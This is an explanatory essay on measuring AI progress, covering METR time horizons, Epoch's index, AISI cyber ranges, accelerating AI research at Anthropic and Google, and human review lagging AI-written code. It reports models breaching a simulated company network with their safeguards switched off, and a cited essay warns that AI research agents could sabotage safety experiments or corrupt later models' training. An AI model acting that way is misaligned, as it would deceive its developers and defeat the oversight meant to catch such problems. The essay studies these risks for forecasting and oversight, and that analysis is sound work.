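METR's time horizons are the best-known record of AI progress over several years. METR timed people with relevant expertise on many tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs, and read the time horizon off that curve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete only tasks that take programmers about two seconds. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks of around three hours, about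 5,400 times as long.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As a check, it estimated the rate for 2023 to 2025 without the shortest tasks, and the result was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. The horizon at 80% success was about five times shorter but followed a similar trend.

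Progress then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. By November 2026 it had fallen to the 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Faisal reported.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
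| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| To November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Greenblatt had seen reasonable grounds for expecting a jump in 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, and several were training models much larger than GPT-4. If everything had worked well, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. At the historical rate, reaching eight hours would have taken about another year, so an eight-hour model in August would have been a clear discontinuity. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

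The best candidate for a jump came in early 2026. In January, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

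At one doubling every seven months, going from five hours to 12 would take almost nine months. That looks like a modest jump, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. The low end would be less than three weeks of progress at the old rate and the high end more than two years, so the measurement was consistent with anything from no jump to a very large one.

### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

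METR's tests were running out of difficult tasks. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of ten hours or fifty. Cotra adds that METR had often guessed how long a person would need for the longest tasks instead of timing someone.

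In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimates became more precise, but the horizons of previously tested models also changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Researchers who compare an old model's score on the earlier version with a new model's score on version 1.1 could therefore see a jump caused only by the change of test.

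By June, the larger set was no longer enough either. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", partly because of a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, the model's developer. This judgment is weaker support for continuity than a measurement would be, because a test that doesn't set an upper limit cannot rule out a large jump.

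The 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The open-ended tasks matter because developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by these results.

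METR had seen signs of the same weakness in Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Progress on judgement may therefore be slower than the horizon suggests. It could also be less even, but no comparable record is long enough to tell.

Uncertainty about the length of the horizons has less effect on estimates of their growth rate. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time. However, if the people METR timed on harder tasks were also more skilled, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower. METR has not published the data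 needed to check this.

Fithian found a different distortion. For AI models, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a small improvement in ability could greatly lengthen a model's horizon within that range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. The leading models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this distortion cannot explain why they have grown faster since.

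### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second record

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a partial check, because it draws on many benchmarks besides METR's tasks. A ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. When Epoch launched it, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

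The best scores have risen fairly steadily. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out a little under 14 months later. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It came out in about September 2026, so the 16-point gain over GPT-5 took roughly 13 months. On these figures, progress was slightly slower in the second period.

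By contrast, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Both findings can be true, because a single company can speed up without the best score across all companies rising faster, for example if that company starts from behind. A comparison between two endpoints would also miss any change of pace in between.

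The index has its own weaknesses. Epoch recalculates all scores together whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if that model hasn't been retested. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores. And a single number hides uneven progress, since a jump in one skill might barely move the general score. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

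### Zero Energy, a test that models failed and then always passed

Cybersecurity is the area where a jump in one skill seems most likely. For several years, progress there looked gradual. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete in half of attempts grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, with an estimated doubling time of eight months or less. Average success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025.

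AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. Its success rate rose gradually, with an early version completing the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and a later one in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If all the steps were equally hard and one mistake ended the attempt, those results would imply 96.3% and 98.4% accuracy per step.

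Progress was less gradual on the next range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated technical fault stopping the twelfth. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

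Zero Energy simulates a company network whose designers had analysed likely threats and had the security design reviewed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that, unlike in many tests, the designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own, which they did without human help. Other conditions made the test easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting with attacks, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave extra access at the start. The result does not show what the public versions of these models would do, or how they would fare against a company whose security staff were watching.

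It is also unclear whether the models' ability jumped or whether a modest gain carried them over the threshold of a pass-or-fail test. AI Impacts' method cannot measure the change, because success on Zero Energy started from zero. Broader measures changed much less. GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index, a gain that would have taken less than three months at the pace of progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the two models tied at 61 on another general index. On the company's index for coding agents, GPT-6 Astra led by only two points, though it used a third as much text.

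Tests of separate cyber skills also found smaller differences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the two models on three groups of short challenges.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Small differences like these can decide whether a long attack succeeds. If an attack needs 20 separate successes, a model that manages each one 85% of the time completes the whole attack about 4% of the time. At 99%, it completes the attack 82% of the time. Epoch finds a milder form of this effect in some ordinary benchmarks, where a small rise in general capability raises a model's scores from low to high. Zero Energy may be an extreme case of this pattern.

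The change seems too large for a threshold alone to explain. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 22% would fail all 12 about one time in twenty, and one with a true rate of 76% would succeed 11 times out of 11 about as often. So even on a cautious reading, the success rate rose from about 22% to about 76%. If the attack were a chain of equal steps with no way to recover from a mistake, the error rate per step would have had to fall more than fivefold. With errors halving every 3.6 months, that would take about nine months, roughly three times as much progress as the gap on Epoch's index.

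The scores of 100% could hide part of that gain, because a test cannot measure ability beyond what a perfect score requires. GPT-6 Astra may also have gained one ability that the attack required and GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. Most plausibly, cyber ability improved faster than general ability, and the pass mark made the improvement look like a change from no ability to full ability. AISI describes a rapid advance since April, and Irregular describes a sharp increase. How far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed runs would be better evidence than the failures alone.

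For someone defending a network like Zero Energy, the capability level at which models can breach it matters more than their score on a general index. The network withstood one model, but its successor breached it every time, and neither general index would have predicted that. There are probably other thresholds at higher capability levels, since Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

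### Benchmarks compared with real work

All these records come from tests, and the trend in real work may be different. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their internal work. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam used horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, were too high by factors of 111 and 114.

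Those first two ratios compare the same models on benchmarks and at work. Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than would be expected from the scenario or the benchmark trend.

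Part of this gap was predictable, because METR's original paper had already found that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. In an independent test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

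Naam's critics object that the index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. Epoch's conversion between index points and time horizons was only approximate, and it dates from the launch of the index. But the conversion is unlikely to be off by a factor of 33. An error that large would be about five doublings, or 25 points on the index, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

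Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. Benchmark designers try to include only tasks that somebody can complete, whereas a real request may be too vague or depend on a file the model cannot open. Suppose 15% of requests at a company are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then complete 94% of the possible ones. If its failure rate is constant over a task, its horizon at 94% is about a quarter of its horizon at 80%. On the more flexible curve that Ord later accepted, it is about a ninth. In this example, a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and work would shrink to between four- and ninefold. The remaining gap is still large, but much of the original one would be due to impossible requests rather than the model.

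The comparison also includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed data. If Anthropic's models were far ahead at real work, data from OpenAI and Google would not show it. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing such data and for making METR remove the most compelling evidence from its study of progress at the company.

If the gap stayed the same size, the workplace horizon would double as often as the benchmark one, so the gap would not affect the question of continuity. If the gap is widening, as Naam finds, real work is improving more slowly than the benchmarks, but the comparison gives no evidence that it is improving in jumps. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle either point. An average over all of a company's tasks could also stay nearly flat while agents went from useless to reliable at one kind of job, and the people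 overseeing that job would notice the change long before it appeared in the average.

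## When AI speeds up its own development

Agents are getting better at AI research, among other jobs. If an AI system helps researchers build a better one, which then helps more with the next, progress can keep accelerating. Developers call this recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) describes two views of it. Some observers expect fully automated research to bring much faster progress and leave people less able to understand and control AI. Others see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

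### When the feedback loop speeds up

Software quality here means how much ability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally able AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done.

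If r is 1, each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 78% more research than the last while the workforce still grows by 100%, so it takes 11% less time (1.78 / 2 = 0.89). If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 138% more research and 19% more time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

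The table shows how long the doublings would take, in months, if the first took six.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 5.3 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 6 | 12 |
| Tenth | 2.1 | 6 | 28.5 |
| All ten together | 38 | 60 | 148 |

So whether r is above or below 1 determines the long-run course of progress, but the difference would be hard to notice at the start. The second doubling takes 5.3 months in one case and 7.1 in the other, and existing measures of AI progress could easily miss that gap. A value below 1 also doesn't rule out a burst of progress. If a developer replaced a few thousand human researchers with a far larger AI workforce, the pace would jump at once and then gradually slow.

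Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from past growth in effort and quality. Computing power grew over the same years, so some of the improvement credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. The value of r would also fall as researchers used up the easier ideas.

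### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, makes this objection using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Training a large model takes months, and new data centres take years to build. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, doing the other half instantly would only halve the total time.

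In a milder version of the objection, labour and experiments have equal weight, so doubling the workforce on the same chips raises research output by only 41%. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality would then take 26% longer than the one before. Progress would speed up only if r were above 2, which is well above Forethought's central value but within its range.

Better software may ease the shortage of computing power by letting each experiment use less of it. But researchers have to test some ideas on models close in size to the largest, and the largest models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading developers to estimate how well labour can substitute for computing power. They found that it substituted easily in one version of their analysis but hardly at all in another, which took account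 of the growing size of the leading models.

Evidence from programming is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was no worse or wordier than before. Others at METR disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time at all, their output could only double, and so could the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either the proportions are not fixed or much of the extra code adds little. One of Kwa's readers found that easier coding made it possible to test more product ideas, but that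 good ones turned up about as often as before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the whole loop comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

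METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. This was a judgement based on everything METR saw. The published part of that evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.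 The METR team did not all agree on the twofold figure.

It also matters whether the pace rose lastingly or progress jumped once, because one unusually good model would not show that a feedback loop was at work. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged. The newer, unreleased models do not fit that pattern. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well.

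METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

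For now, AI mostly seems to help people do research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers, however, described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. METR also found no bottleneck holding back progress, which is directly relevant to the objection about computing power, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis from the published version.

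Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Partway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. The published scores are good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for how much it sped up, and especially for how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

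### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help Anthropic's researchers would need for the pace of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Better models come mainly from more training compute and better software. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so software had to provide all of the acceleration. Software would have to improve three times as fast if each source had supplied half of the earlier progress, or two and a half times as fast if software had supplied two-thirds. Cotra widens this to a factor of two to three because the overall speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

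The next step assumes that better software depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so increasing output two to three times takes four to nine times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Developers used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. To keep up the higher pace without buying chips any faster, Anthropic needs its total research labour to grow faster too. Hiring alone cannot provide that, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, this uplift has reached about tenfold.

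Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. They would also think, read and talk ten times as fast, which is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten. Under the test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company has a fourfold uplift if it would be equally happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing even a fourfold uplift at the time.

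Cotra's result is very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose software supplied half of the earlier growth. If Anthropic's overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, software must improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times the labour. If overall progress is three times as fast, the same calculation gives 25 times the labour. The estimated labour uplift therefore varies almost tenfold across METR's range for the speed-up, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation also gives labour and experiments equal weight for convenience.

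In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a figure similar to Cotra's. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to two times. The gain in value may be smaller partly because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for chips, and the researcher may learn nothing from it.

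Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation from a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. But one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether the speed-up will compound. By Cotra's reasoning, research keeps getting harder, so AI's help has to grow just to keep progress at twice the old rate. For progress to speed up further, that help must grow faster than the difficulty does, which again depends on r and on the supply of computing power.

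### Google DeepMind's different result

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly sped up Google DeepMind's progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

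This happened while AI was taking over most of the programming. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or to contribute. If writing code had been the lab's main bottleneck, such a rapid shift should have sped up progress.

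The 88% figure is a rough measure of how much people contribute. According to Huxiu, Google counted a change as fully autonomous only if a person gave the AI instructions fewer than three times, which was true of 11.9% of changes. The remaining 88.1% therefore includes both changes where an engineer rewrote a core part of the program and changes where someone typed three short corrections. That share could stay high even as people did less work on each change, or drop quickly once agents needed two instructions instead of three.

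On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities and faster releases. He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. His claim and the October finding could both be true, because such help could be important without raising the pace of progress. If research is getting harder, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the old rate. Google also released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but frequent releases do not show that capabilities are rising faster. The lab might have sped up since October, though an interview is weaker evidence for that than a measured index.

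The findings for Google and Anthropic may differ because Anthropic has better models for research or uses them more. The companies' internal indexes may also differ, and Google assessed itself while METR assessed Anthropic from outside. Together, the findings suggest that AI can write nearly all of a lab's code before progress speeds up much, and that at least one lab has probably already reached a larger speedup.

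### How forecasters responded

METR's assessment surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the group's forecasters in the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress substantially. Before the update, the forecaster who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of outperforming top experts at virtually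 all tasks before 2028.

The main evidence for the shorter forecast was the estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast and the estimate are not independent signs of acceleration. If METR's figure turned out to be 1.3, much of the reason for shortening the forecast would disappear. Naam found that AI's performance in real work was far behind both the benchmarks and the *AI 2027* projections, which gives some further grounds for caution. But for the loop to start, a developer needs AI to be good at AI research, and AI could reach that point while remaining poor at many other jobs.

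### Oversight that runs on calendar time

Acceleration affects oversight even if it never compounds. During a three-month audit, AI makes three months of progress at the old pace, or six months' worth at twice the pace. If software quality doubles every six months, it improves by half a doubling during the audit. By the tenth doubling at r = 1.2, it would improve by almost one and a half doublings in that time. The audit's findings would be further out of date even if the auditors worked as quickly and carefully as before.

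METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the delay in practice. METR published its review of the February 2026 report in May and its review of the August report in November. The later one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. It was published just over 16 weeks after that date, about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double at the latest reported rate.

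Outsiders can also have the wrong figures while they wait. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, according to Brinsa, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have learned this from product launches, because Anthropic's staff were already working with models it had not released.

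A model's time in public use can also give reviewers evidence that they cannot get any other way. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for some time without any reports that it had automated a key field of research. Faster progress does not shorten the time needed to gather this kind of evidence, and if developers replace models more quickly, each model will have a shorter record when its successor arrives.

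Hiring more reviewers shortens an audit only where they can divide up the work. Ten people can read ten sets of records at once, but they cannot gain three months of experience with a model in nine days. So acceleration could be a change in kind for reviews that depend on a record of use. Other parts of a review can speed up along with development. For example, METR used AI to analyse Anthropic's data, and a developer could give evaluators access before its own staff start using a new model. Passing a law is harder to speed up because elected representatives and the public need time to understand and debate a proposal.

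In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether human oversight of AI research can keep pace as the research accelerates. They propose metrics to track both, since existing benchmarks may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. An accompanying essay of the same name warns that AI systems doing the research could sabotage safety experiments or corrupt the training of later models. Late discovery would then be more serious, because developers might already have used the affected results to build the next system.

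Another option is to slow the loop. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days for newly trained breakthrough models. As Huxiu describes the plan, a developer could not use such a model to build the next generation during that time. Work with older models could presumably continue, so progress would not stop. But a fixed wait has more effect as the loop gets faster. A 90-day wait would lengthen a one-year cycle by about a quarter and double a three-month cycle.

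## Human review when AI produces more than people can read

Faster development also gives people more to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand. Programming is a good place to check this because software companies record who reviewed each change to their code and how long the review took.

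### A queue near its limit

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 40 code changes a day, and changes arrive at random moments. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average number of working days between a change's arrival and the end of its review:

average time = 1 / (40 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average time to clear one change | Average number of changes in the queue |
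|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 days | 3 |
| 38 | 0.5 days | 19 |
| 39 | 1 day | 39 |
| 40 or more | no limit | grows without end |

If arrivals start at 30 a day and grow by a steady 3% a month, clearing a change takes less than an hour at first and half a day after eight months. A month later it takes more than a day, and a month after that arrivals exceed the team's limit of 40 a day. The excess then adds to the backlog. At 42 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by two changes a day, or about 500 in a working year.

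The formula treats the whole team as a single reviewer who takes changes in the order they arrive. It assumes that changes arrive independently, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that nobody hurries, skips a change or gives up waiting. It also gives a long-run average, which a real queue with 39 arrivals a day would take months to settle at. A team whose workload is growing would therefore see a less abrupt decline than the table suggests.

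When changes arrive at random, delays lengthen before the team reaches its limit, which at least gives it some warning. If changes arrived at even intervals and all took equally long to review, no queue would form below 40 a day.

A team can also reach the limit without any increase in new work, because each change that reviewers send back for correction later returns to the queue. If 30 new changes arrive each day and reviewers send back a quarter of everything they look at, they face 40 reviews a day. An AI system that produces more changes and slightly worse ones therefore adds both new reviews and repeat reviews.

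Crossing this threshold does not create a new kind of situation. The backlog rarely grows indefinitely, because people stop behaving as the formula assumes.

### How one company kept up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where this happened. In June 2025 its technology chief set engineers the goal of doubling the number of changes they merged into the company's shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

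| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved without comment about twice as many as before. Careful reading therefore stayed near a fixed capacity, and the extra changes got a quick approval or no human review. The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also tripled, the number without human review rose about ninefold.

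The company's code did not obviously get worse. Engineers later undid a slightly smaller share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects and give little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

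Skimming is not a change in kind, because with twice as many reviewers of the same ability, this company could have gone back to reading as it did before.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of changes in full and let the rest through. This works well for common faults. If one change in 20 is faulty, a reviewer who reads 45 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fault. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, the reviewer needs to read about 2,300 for the same chance. Sampling shows how often faults occur but cannot be relied on to stop any particular one, so it suits mistakes that a company can safely fix later.

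### Firms that reviewed more strictly

A much larger study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), found a different response. It used data from a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the two Harvard economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

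The November version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main results. After firms adopted coding agents, the number of proposed changes rose by 35.7%, but resolved work items rose by only 13.7%, a borderline result. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5% longer.

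The results so far are consistent with overloaded reviewers, but others are not. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Firms also seem to have shifted labour towards review, with an estimated 22.7% less going into coding and 43.4% more into review. In the simple queue, 35.7% more arrivals would take a team from 30 a day to almost 41, just past its limit, but a firm can raise that limit by putting more labour into review.

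Woodruff had argued earlier the same week that most teams respond to large amounts of code by approving it without reading it properly, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. However, firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than others, and the number of bug reports doesn't show how many failures were serious.

He and colleagues' company probably differed because it had set a public target for merged changes, which slow reviews made harder to reach. The result for the 655 firms is an average, which could include some firms that read more carefully and others that hardly read at all. Figures from the analytics vendor Faros AI, cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), show both responses among 22,000 developers. From their organisations' periods of lowest AI use to those of highest use, the median time in review rose more than fivefold,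 and merges without any review rose by 31.3%.

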